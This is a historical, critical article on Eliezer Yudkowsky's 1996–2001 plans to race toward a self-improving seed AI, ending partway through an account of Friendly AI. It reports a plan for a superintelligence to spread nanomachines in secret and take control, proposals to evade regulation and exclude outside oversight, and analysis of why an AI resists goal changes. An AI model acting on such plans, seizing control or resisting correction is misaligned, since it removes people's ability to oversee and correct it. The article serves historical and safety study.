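# Yudkowsky's early plan to accelerate the Singularity through seed AI, 1996–2001

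## "Staring into the Singularity" (1996): the first case for speed

Between 1996 and 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, argued that people should build a self-improving AI as fast as they could. He first made the case in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he posted online in November 1996, aged 17. In January 2000 he published a detailed programme, *The Plan to Singularity*, and that July he helped found the Singularity Institute to carry it out. He later rejected the strategy and is now among the best-known opponents of building superhuman AI.

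The idea behind the essay dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that outdid every human at such work could therefore design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the event its lasting name, the Singularity, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and gave 2005 to 2030 as the likely range. He wrote that progress would be much faster once greater minds drove it, and that people's old models of the world would fail beyond that point. Yudkowsky used the word more narrowly, to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in a computer or in an improved brain.

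The other technology in the story is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects atom by atom using machines that can also copy themselves. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), along with the fear of "gray goo", in which the machines copy themselves out of control and consume the living world. Enthusiasts discussed these ideas on the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky announced his essay. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) introduced the Extropians to readers of the London *Observer* as libertarians who wanted to live for ever, travel through space and privatise the oceans.

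By 1998 Yudkowsky was also writing about a "seed AI", an AI that starts below human level but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again. Seed AI became the centre of his plans, though in 1996 he had still thought AI was the least promising route to the Singularity.

### What survives from 1996

On 18 November 1996, in a message headed *Sites*, Yudkowsky told the list that he had published two pages. One was "Algernon's Law", a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology. The other was "Staring into the Singularity", which he described as an attempt to impress on readers how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The second page included what he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

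The version of the essay now in circulation, Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, is dated 27 May 2001. The earliest copy that readers have traced is from 2000 and already links to the Singularity Institute, so not all of its wording can date from 1996. Only the announcement and some passages that Yudkowsky copied into mailing-list posts over the following weeks are dated 1996. By 1998 he was unhappy with the original. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled that a sentence of Vinge's had shown him how he would spend his life, and that a few months later he published the essay and "got large chunks of it wrong".

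The essay's firmly dated passages concern comprehension. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, posted on 3 December, Yudkowsky (1996) quoted the essay's definition of smartness as the measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He then described a "Perceptual Transcend", a step up after which everything a mind could once only comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything it could invent becomes obvious. A mind one such step above humanity would take in all human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with a great deal of computing power. He left open whether new kinds of thought would also appear.

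In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a list member who signed as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) asked why anyone should expect ever higher levels of intelligence. The post borrowed three imaginary programming languages from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. BlooP can run only loops with a preset limit. FlooP has no such limit and can compute anything that any computer can. GlooP would be more powerful still, but Hofstadter introduces it to explain that, as far as anyone knows, no such language is possible. The post compared Yudkowsky to someone who sees that FlooP surpasses BlooP and concludes that a GlooP must surpass FlooP. Yudkowsky answered that equivalence in principle hardly matters if a human brain would need billions of years to simulate the greater mind's thoughts.

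That answer adequately supports a case about speed, since a mind that differs from ours only in pace could still leave us far behind. It gives weaker support to the claim that nobody can say anything about what such a mind will do. Finney (1998) suggested later in the same debate that even ants can predict some human behaviour.

Other members disliked the whole subject. In *Singularity-worship*, Eric Watt Forste (1996) quoted Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, who saw no more support for the Singularity than for "the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat" and wanted a well-researched paper. Forste added that no one agreed on what the Singularity was, when it would come or whether it would be good. In an earlier post, *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) responded to the complaint that the idea bred passivity by saying that he was urging the reverse: "we should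 make transhumans ASAP and they'll handle everything else".

### The doubling series

The essay's most quoted lines make a different argument, based on hardware. They survive only in the later text, and Papworth (2005) copied them onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky begins with the familiar rule that computing speed doubles every two years. He then restates it as every two years of *work*, and then as every two *subjective* years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. The three versions are equivalent while humans do the research, but they differ once AIs do it on the computers they are improving.

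Suppose the AIs start level with humans. They need two years for the first doubling. Now they think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years pass in one calendar year, and the two after that in six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, the machines run 2ⁿ times as fast and 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. After ten doublings, they run 1,024 times as fast, and about a day and a half of the fourth year remains. Human engineers working at the old pace would have made the machines only four times as fast in the same period.

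Yudkowsky compared computing speeds with an estimate of the brain's raw power and got a starting date of 2021, adding that he would "like to do it sooner". The date depends heavily on the inputs. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, which he updated in 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and a reader's own computer at a hundred-millionth of that. At one doubling every two years, the home computer would catch up in about 2053. But he also mentioned IBM's plan for a machine capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second by 2005. At the same rate, closing the remaining factor of a hundred would take about thirteen years, which brings the date to 2018.

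The series adds up to four years only because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of subjective work. If each one instead takes *r* times as much as the one before, the total is 4/(2 − *r*) years, which is four years when *r* is 1 and eight when *r* is 1.5. When *r* reaches 2, the sum has no limit, and the AIs produce a doubling every two years, just as human engineers did. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection to Vinge in 1998. He argued that people make the easy improvements first, and that decades of better design software had made engineers more capable without accelerating Moore's Law because the design problems had also become harder.

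Yudkowsky's series also leaves out delays that faster thinking cannot shorten. Max More, a philosopher and the leading Extropian, objected that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people and firms. If every doubling required three months of factory time, the intervals would stop shrinking at three months. Speed would still grow sixteenfold a year, but it would never reach infinity.

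A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, uses computer chess to illustrate what greater speed achieves. Over more than thirty years of exponential growth in computing, playing strength on the standard Elo scale rose in a nearly straight line. The comparison depends on the scale, since each equal gain in Elo points multiplies the odds of beating an older program by the same factor. Still, it shows that making a researcher a thousand times faster need not make them a thousand times better.

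The practical argument survives these objections because it does not depend on reaching infinity. Ten quick doublings would transform research whether or not an eleventh followed. But the objections do remove the schedule, which Yudkowsky himself came to treat as the hard part. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he asked how far Moore's Law would shift if Intel's engineers had far slower or far faster computers. He guessed that the doubling time would go from eighteen months to nineteen or seventeen, respectively, because computing power was not, as far as he knew, what held the engineers back. Those engineers are human, so the guess does not directly contradict a series in which the researchers themselves speed up. But it makes finding the bottleneck central, and the essay's opening does not discuss bottlenecks. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) went further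 and treated the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" (in the terms used above, the value of *r*) as an open question. He asked each side to write down its curve and say which alternatives history had already ruled out.

### The Interim Meaning of Life

Yudkowsky needed an argument about goals to justify bringing about the Singularity, because a forecast that it will come quickly doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. The fullest early version of that argument is in his post of 3 December 1996.

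Most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. Yudkowsky wrote that every such chain ends in wants that evolution or upbringing put there, none of which justifies itself. He called a goal that did justify itself the Meaning of Life, likened it to a First Cause, and inferred that it would hold for every observer. He could not work out what it was, but he thought a greater mind might. He concluded that the sensible thing to do in the meantime was to bring about that mind, and so to "Find the Meaning via Singularity".

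Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that a greater mind should be built "as fast as possible." A person who does not know what is worth doing might prefer one that arrives ten years later but is better understood. Haste makes sense only if waiting does some harm and it matters little what sort of mind comes first.

Yudkowsky believed both. On the first, he held that any entity able to question all its goals would follow the same chain of reasoning, arrive at the same Meaning and act on it. He therefore expected "Powers", his term from Vinge's fiction for such entities, to be ethical. He advised against building in anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, because such a constraint could backfire. When challenged on this the day before, he had conceded that he could not disprove the existence of Powers without ethics. Whether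 a mind obeyed the morality it discovered would depend on how far it could redesign itself and on how its pleasure centres were wired. He called it "just my professional opinion" that any Power smart enough to threaten humanity would obey. Hara Ra (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replaced "Powers" with "God" in the passage and concluded that it read as theology.

The concession matters more than its tone suggests, because it separates knowing what is right from wanting it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher on the same list, addressed this difference in 1998. He argued that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it, and that intelligence alone would give it no reason to replace them with worthier ones. He thought the only implausible thing about a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches was that anyone would choose to build it.

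Yudkowsky answered Bostrom in February 1999 with something closer to a proof. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions*, imagined an AI that starts with no goals at all. Either some goal has nonzero value, with unknown probability *u*, or every goal has zero value. In the second case all choices are equally good, so it contributes nothing to any comparison. The worth of an action is

*u* × (its value if some goal matters) + (1 − *u*) × 0,

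and the ranking of actions comes out the same for any *u* above zero. The AI can therefore act as if something matters. It does not know what, but thinking harder about the question is a step towards almost any answer, so it acquires the goal of becoming more intelligent. The same reasoning, he thought, would generate goals in an AI that already had some from its programmers, and the two sets might conflict. He preferred to explain reasons to the machine and leave it without imposed goals.

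Yudkowsky built this into his FAQ on the meaning of life, telling readers that humanity's role was to "become or create our successors". In section 2.5, he asked whether an AI with a blank slate could reason its way to any nonzero goals, and answered "Yes." A later LessWrong post, *Real meaning of life has been found*, quotes that section.

Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, attacked the opening premise that value is either objective or nonexistent. Dan Fabulich's own goals had value to him and to nobody else, so they fit neither case. If value is always value *to* someone, a greater mind can learn everything about what Fabulich wants and still not want it. A commenter under the LessWrong post pointed out another problem, that an AI with no goals has no reason to begin the calculation. The algebra is sound for comparing the actions of an agent that already cares about doing whatever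 is worth doing, but it cannot make an agent care. Yudkowsky (1997) had already seen part of this difficulty, writing in *Re: Boredom* that an objective goal might have to be engineered, since he could point to nothing in the world as evidence that one already existed.

### The cost of waiting

For Yudkowsky, delaying the Singularity meant more suffering and death. In the surviving text of the essay, he declares that he has had enough of torture chambers, disease, old age and hunger, and of a planetary death rate of 150,000 people a day. At that rate, about 55 million people die in each year of delay. He hoped the Singularity would do much more than relieve suffering. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote of "the prospect of endless growth for every human being".

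The appeal to the daily dead is the most persuasive part of the case, but it conflicts with the rest. Under the Interim argument, nobody yet knows what has value, while this appeal depends on human lives having value. It also depends on the Singularity saving people. By September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that this would stop them "taking us apart for spare atoms". He wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" as the probabilities of such outcomes varied between 0% and 90%. An advocate who opposes waiting because people die in the meantime cannot also be indifferent to whether the project kills everyone. Yudkowsky could be so calm because he assumed that a smarter mind will do what is right, and his later refutation of his own argument began from that premise.

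Nanotechnology played little part in Yudkowsky's 1996 case for haste, though he knew it was dangerous. In his post of 2 December he listed what people should work on, in order: intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology, faster computers and artificial intelligence. He put AI last because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything so complex. Enhancement came first because it might take only two years and would produce people able to handle everything else, including a nanotechnology that, he wrote, "will turn the Earth into gray goo". He already wanted greater intelligence in place before nanotechnology, but he meant enhanced human intelligence and set no date by which it had to arrive.

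Both things changed within a few years. The idea of a seed AI, which need not match a human at the start, answered Yudkowsky's doubt about who could write one. By 1998 he was describing war fought with nanotechnology as a worse prospect than nuclear war, and reaching the Singularity quickly through AI as the way to avoid it. He worked out the deadline, developing AI before nanotechnology, in *The Plan to Singularity*.

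## "The Plan to Singularity" (2000): building AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians on the first day of 2000. The Plan was about 400 kilobytes long, covered programming languages, fundraising, publicity and patents, and had a target date of 2010. Most of it concerns how to build an AI, but Yudkowsky based the date on nanotechnology, writing, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, and he saw no way out except creating better minds.

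Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that killed all intelligent life in the Solar System, because only that would rule out a Singularity for good. A war that killed billions but left survivors would probably count as a partial failure.

### The deadline

Yudkowsky dated technologies in CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") time. A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace without intervention. Each date also assumes that none of the other technologies arrives first and speeds up its development.

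| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2012 (even odds), then 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children, now old enough to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |

Yudkowsky based his estimate of when nanotechnology would arrive on Drexler, whom a magazine had quoted in 1995 as expecting it in 2015. From this he estimated a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a 50% chance by 2012. He then moved the 50% date to 2010 or earlier because of news of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments. Elsewhere in the Plan he feared that the real deadline might be closer to 2005.

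On these figures, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. It would have to arrive ten years ahead of its CRNS date to finish in 2010, and fifteen years ahead to finish in 2005. The curve shows why he preferred 2005. If early and late surprises are equally likely, it gives nanotechnology roughly a 12% chance of arriving by 2005, a 37% chance by 2010 and a 97% chance by 2020. With the midpoint at 2010, a project that met its target would still have only a 50% chance of finishing before nanotechnology arrived.

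Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and would need huge laboratories. Altering adult brains looked closer, but it required hospitals, surgeons and brain-imaging equipment. Yudkowsky chose AI because he thought it was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate.

Yudkowsky called the dates "best guesses", and at least one, 2040 for uploading, had a weak basis. After a list member who signed as den Otter questioned it in August 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) conceded in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* that the paper he had been citing for the date proposed only a wiring diagram of the brain. He thought he remembered the date from somewhere else, and he used it again in the Plan.

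### Why nanowar seemed likely

Nuclear powers have deterred one another partly because each can see roughly what the others are building and can strike back after an attack. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would remove both conditions. In January 1999 he told the list that nanoweapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, that a country could develop them with less visible warning, and that whoever struck first would have the advantage. A nuclear power that saw a rival about to acquire them might attack while it still could.

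Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to arrive before any means of defense or escape. In the exchange with den Otter, he guessed that military "goo" would follow three months after the first working nanotechnology. Spaceships would take six months, shields against accidental gray goo a year, and a working lunar colony two years. He thought no shield would ever stop goo designed as a weapon. Den Otter expected people to escape into space before the worst happened. Yudkowsky replied that the American government would confiscate the technology long before then, leading to either a dictatorship or a nanowar.

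Den Otter also asked why, if Yudkowsky believed all this, he did nothing to obstruct nanotechnology. Yudkowsky answered that he could influence only the most responsible researchers, so obstructing them would hand the lead to less responsible ones, and that attacks on them would invite attacks on AI researchers. Den Otter's strongest point was that a superintelligence would be a far more formidable weapon than any goo. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that "an AI can have a conscience". He then wondered whether any technology able to save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier. The race argument works only if the answer is no, and he offered only the hope that an AI would pass quickly from too stupid to be dangerous to too intelligent for anyone to misuse.

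### The decision rule

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between futures "navigation". Its basic rule is to multiply the value of each possible future by the probability that an action leads to it, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total. In his example, action A1 has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while action A2 has chances of 20% and 45%.

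He assigned no values to the outcomes, so the ones used here are purely illustrative. Let the Singularity be worth 1, nanowar −*L*, and everything else 0. Then

A1 = 0.50 − 0.30*L*

A2 = 0.45 − 0.20*L*

and A2 wins when *L* is greater than 0.5. Anyone who thinks nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good should therefore accept a slightly smaller chance of the Singularity in exchange for a safer world. The case for A2 becomes stronger if "everything else" includes futures in which the Singularity comes later, because A2 leaves 35% of the probability there and A1 only 20%.

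Yudkowsky concluded that the size of the shift in probabilities matters more than the probabilities themselves, so a project that will probably fail can still be worth attempting. He also used this rule to argue against infighting. Someone who would prefer the first superhuman mind to be an uploaded human should not sabotage AI projects, he argued, because the fight would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

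Yudkowsky admitted that he had never done the arithmetic for a real decision. He thought estimates correct to within a factor of ten were enough to give clear advice, and that navigation was the wrong tool when they were not enough. His example fails this test for moderate values of *L*. An estimate of 1 favours A2, but A1 is better if the true figure is a tenth of that.

A more serious weakness is that the rule assigns the same value to every kind of Singularity. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all" about which kind it got. If some kinds are as bad as nanowar, a rushed project could make a Singularity more likely and still leave everyone worse off. This objection later turned him against the plan.

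### From Flare to Elisson

Yudkowsky worked backwards from Elisson, a seed AI he had described in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he published online in 1998. He looked for simpler software that could lead to it, and in the early hours of 28 April 1999 he noted that he might be able to map the whole path.

The path starts with Flare, a proposed programming language. Flare programs, their data and their running state would all be written in XML, a text format that makes it easy to attach labelled notes to anything. Yudkowsky reasoned that people think by noting facts about things, so a language built on notes would be closer to human thought. He had half a megabyte of design notes but no finished design.

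Volunteers would also help to build Aicore, an open-source AI framework. Its building blocks were "domdules", or domain modules, each covering one subject. A domdule for a company's cash flow would contain data structures representing the payments, and small routines to detect simple facts about them. It would connect those facts to goals so that the AI could invent solutions. An AI that had learned to spot anomalies in one subject could then look for them in another. Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in areas from game-playing to chip design.

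Yudkowsky thought the natural subject for an AI was source code. People have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so he compared a programmer to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel. An AI that could perceive code directly would find bugs and make software cheaper to write. Businesses would adopt it for the savings, and the industry around it would pay for most of the later development. Eventually the AI would translate freely between Flare, other languages and machine code. At this stage, which he called the self-optimizing compiler, the AI would be able to read and improve its own program.

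He doubted that this would be enough to start a Singularity, because optimizing a program does not require much creativity. A dedicated research team would therefore turn the best version of Aicore into Elisson. The team would explain to Elisson every part of its design and the reasoning behind it, and give it the goal of thinking better.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) had already explained why he expected the last stage to be fast. He was answering Max More, who did not doubt that human-level AI was possible but did not see why it should leap straight to superintelligence. Yudkowsky related an AI's intelligence to its computing power and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from that power. A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent still. For illustration, if each gain produces another *k* times as large and *k* is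 ½, the gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never total more than 2, and the AI stalls. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky expected the AI to stall until it understood its own architecture, and then to quickly pass human level.

Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that every mind gets stuck at human level, since nearly all humans have about the same intelligence. He replied that people do not rewire their own brains, so their plateau is weak evidence about a mind that can. This argument removes a reason to expect a stall at human level, but it gives no evidence that *k* ever reaches 1. He described the essay as educated guesses and allowed that, with the wrong balance of power and efficiency, a seed AI might stay at human level for up to ten years. A ten-year delay would have been enough for nanotechnology to arrive first.

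If Elisson seemed able to become a superintelligence, the Singularity Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps two million dollars. To let the AI act on the physical world, Yudkowsky proposed a small laboratory in the Institute's basement with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He guessed that a superintelligence with this equipment would develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or two weeks at most. The nanomachines would spread and copy themselves in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

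The plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe caused by self-copying machines, but it ends with a single new mind controlling such machines all over the Earth. Whether this would prevent a catastrophe depends entirely on that mind's goals.

### The schedule and the money

Yudkowsky hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year. He allowed two to three years for an AI that did something impressive, and at least four before it had many users. He admitted that this made 2005 unrealistic, and it left six years for everything else.

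The funding came in stages, which he warned might be wrong even in order of magnitude:

- **$1,000 to $12,000** would pay the legal costs of a skeleton institute able to accept donations.
- **$100,000 to $1 million** would support two full-time developers, one working on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore.
- **About $10 million** would pay for development teams and writers, who could get as far as necessary along the Flare and Aicore timelines if they had unlimited time.
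- **$100 million to $1 billion or more** would fund the Elisson research and might make it possible to beat the nanowar deadline.

Yudkowsky thought $100,000 would be enough to begin, but that he would need at least $100 million to have a chance of winning the race to build AI before nanotechnology.

He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. Some people might then survive in self-sufficient space stations, which engineers could start designing at once. But he had more confidence in designing a crude seed AI in advance and running it on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. In a mailing-list message that March, Yudkowsky (2000) wished a correspondent luck in preventing nanowar but called the task hopeless in the long run. He asked instead for a delay of at least two years after the first nanocomputers, and for machines capable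 of at least 10¹⁷ operations a second. To be confident of succeeding by brute force, he wanted 10²¹, equivalent to a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed. This fallback conflicts with the rest of his argument because it requires faster progress in the most dangerous technology and a truce far longer than the three months he had allowed for military goo to appear.

### Who would decide

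Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was a board of directors that lost its nerve when the AI was ready. Wealthy donors who had merely thought the Singularity sounded exciting might stop the project or demand "unworkable Asimov Laws". He wanted the people who knew most about the AI to decide how to program it, as they would decide any other engineering question. He rejected control by the board, a government or a vote, even a worldwide one. To protect the engineers, he proposed letting staff leave with the code to start a new institute, and publishing the organisation's accounts and salaries.

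Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have safe goals. Versions of Aicore that could improve themselves might start a Singularity by accident, so he specified an interim goal system for the second major version and a fairly complete one for the third, with nearly all the precautions a true AI would need. But he left the content of those goals to the engineers, because he thought someone who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to choose anything "blatantly suicidal". This arrangement offers some protection against malice but very little against honest mistakes, and it gives nobody outside the project a way to correct them.

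*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) offered a moral safeguard instead. It defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. Singularitarians had to accept for themselves whatever fate they expected for most of humanity, and to count another group's success as their own. These requirements exclude people who want to become gods and leave everyone else behind, but they do not give everyone else a say.

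Yudkowsky expected some of the public, and perhaps governments, to oppose the project. He proposed resisting regulation of AI. If that failed, he proposed evading it, by moving the work abroad if necessary.

### Joy's alternative

Three months after Yudkowsky announced the Plan, Wired (2000) published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy shared much of Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology. He thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, that destructive uses would be easier to develop than constructive ones, and that a global shield might itself attack the living world. But he was equally afraid of intelligent machines, and he concluded that humanity should relinquish the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

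Joy cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, and the international treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed, as a precedent. He conceded that enforcement would be much harder for technologies that companies were developing for profit. It would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and scientists willing to expose violations.

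The Plan already contained Yudkowsky's answer, a maxim he called his Third Threat: "Attempting to suppress a technology only inflicts more damage." He also advised planners to assume that at least one person in any large group will do what the planners fear. In February 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the threats Joy described were more or less real but his remedies were "unworkable". In *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More (2000) added that relinquishment was unethical and would not help humanity survive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) was less absolute. He thought the technologies were inevitable but wanted ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

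The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and secretly built a huge weapons programme, which is the kind of cheating that Yudkowsky's advice anticipates. This example bears on how well a ban works, but it does not show that having no ban would have been safer. Yudkowsky did not provide the evidence needed to support the Third Threat as a general law. He later abandoned it in the case of AI, calling in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs.

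### The forecasts and the record

The nanotechnology forecast failed. Yudkowsky's 95% range ended in 2020, as did Joy's twenty-year timeframe. As of December 2026, nobody has fought a nanowar or built a general-purpose molecular assembler, a machine that builds a wide range of products atom by atom and copies itself. Researchers can move single atoms and fold DNA into designed shapes. People still disagree about whether assemblers are impossible or their development merely lacked money and interest.

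One wrong forecast at 95% confidence does not prove that the estimate was unreasonable in 2000. But the whole case for haste depended on nanotechnology arriving before AI, and AI came first. If Yudkowsky had managed to bring AI forward by ten years to beat nanotechnology, which never appeared, people would have had ten years less to learn how to make AI safe.

Yudkowsky was much more accurate about software. AI did become a tool for programmers, businesses paid for it, and it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which use it to build its successors. But he was wrong about how people would make it. He had denied that a mind could come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", and had expected experts and volunteers to write its faculties by hand. Today's systems are neural networks that learned most of their skill from vast amounts of text and code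 through a general learning procedure.

That difference also undermines Yudkowsky's answer to who should decide. He wanted to leave the choice to the person who understood the AI intimately, and he expected its designers to be able to explain every part of it. A trained network's abilities lie in billions of numbers that its makers did not write and cannot read as they would read a program, so nobody has the understanding he required of the person deciding.

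## The Singularity Institute (2000–2001): what it was founded to do

In July 2000, within seven months of announcing the Plan, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta, Georgia. His co-founders were Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians list, and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the Institute, dates the founding to 22 July. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organisation's present name, gives 27 July. The later date is better supported because it comes from the Institute's own account of its incorporation.

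Individual donors supplied all the money, and their gifts were not tax-deductible until the Institute gained charitable status in April 2001. Yudkowsky, whose title was Research Fellow, was the only researcher. He had budgeted in the Plan for two full-time developers at an early stage, but the Institute did not hire a second full-time employee until March 2004.

### The stated purpose

According to Timelines, the Institute's tax return for 2000 listed its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and the wording stayed the same through 2006. In *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the Institute defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humans and humanity. The tax filings seem to contradict later accounts, which often say that the founders wanted to speed up AI and turned to safety afterwards.

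The return is weak evidence of what the founders intended in July 2000, because a charity files its return after the year it covers and the wording probably dates from 2001. By then Yudkowsky had spent months on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, recalled that in September 2000 he took time off from a longer paper to write "a small subpaper" on it. The subpaper took him eight months and grew to twice the length of the rest of the paper. It is uncertain whether the founders already used the word in July, but safety became a large part of the work only after the Institute existed.

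In its public statements, the Institute put building the AI first. When it gained charitable status, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first superhuman AI. He listed Friendly AI among the subjects the Institute was analysing and had begun to promote to other projects. As late as April 2004, the blog post *The Singularity Institute* quoted the Institute's website as describing a charity "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The Institute did not propose slowing AI down in any of these statements. The filings and the later accounts describe the same project, in which the founders meant to build a superhuman AI themselves and used "Friendly" to name the kind they wanted.

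### From an AI industry to a private team

In the Plan, Yudkowsky had written that a private effort would probably be too slow, and that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He changed his view within months. In May 2000 he published a second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he described in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* as an account of how to build a general intelligence, and a seed AI in particular. On 1 September he marked large parts of the Plan obsolete.

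In a note added to the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. A private research team would design it in three stages. The Institute no longer intended to develop it as open source, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI was harder than he expected.

Yudkowsky's theory of the mind helps explain why a small team seemed sufficient. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that code gives the AI its senses, experience through those senses gives it concepts, and it combines concepts into thoughts. Programmers would have to write only the senses directly, and the AI would build most of the rest through experience and teaching. He had reduced his estimate of the workforce needed from an industry to one team solely because his theory had changed. No working program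 supported the new estimate, as the Institute had still not begun to code its AI in June 2001.

Flare, the programming language proposed in the old plan, lasted a little longer than the rest. The Institute launched it in July 2001 as an open-source project under Dmitriy Myshkin. According to the Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky*, the Institute quietly shelved it within a year, after its analysts decided that inventing a new language for AI only reflected ignorance of the theory behind the problem. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003, which is compatible with an earlier, unannounced halt. By 2005 the Institute expected to use C++ or Java instead.

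### Why rules would not be enough

The Institute published its *Guidelines on Friendly AI* on 14 June 2001, recommending safety features that AI projects should build in before they are needed. *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length work published the next day, explained the reasoning behind the guidelines.

Yudkowsky began with the motives that he thought people wrongly expect an AI to have. A person who gets punched in the nose wants to punch back, but a young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. It would have to invent the idea of retaliation, which evolution gave to humans. He thought an AI would also lack selfishness, resentment and the tendency to abuse power unless someone deliberately added them.

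An AI without bad motives can still be dangerous. Yudkowsky imagined one that controls a city's traffic and whose only goal is to reduce congestion. Even without hostility towards pedestrians, it might start running them over to increase speeds, because its goal doesn't include keeping them alive.

Yudkowsky thought that a rule against killing people, with more rules added for the cases it missed, was a hopeless way to constrain a mind that could rewrite itself. Any rule can be obeyed literally in ways that defeat its purpose, as when a golem told to dig a ditch digs for ten miles. More safeguards might catch some of these misreadings, but they would come into play only after the AI had begun to want the wrong thing, and Yudkowsky wrote that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

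He pointed out that people do not misread their own intentions in this way. Someone who decides to cross the street does not worry about accidentally deciding to pave it over. He therefore wanted the AI to share the purposes from which people derive their rules. Programmers would certainly make mistakes in describing those purposes, so the AI also needed the goal of finding and correcting them.

### Goals as hypotheses

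An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. Suppose it has three ultimate goals and its programmers want to delete one. If it agrees, its future self will pursue only the other two. That is a loss by the goals it has now, so it resists.

Yudkowsky proposed a design he called "external reference semantics". The AI treats its current goals as an uncertain description of something outside itself, called Friendliness, and treats what its programmers say as evidence about Friendliness. It therefore has a reason to accept corrections, because they make its description more accurate.

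He illustrated this with an AI that is 90% sure some action is Friendly. In 100,000 possible cases, it expects the following:

| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

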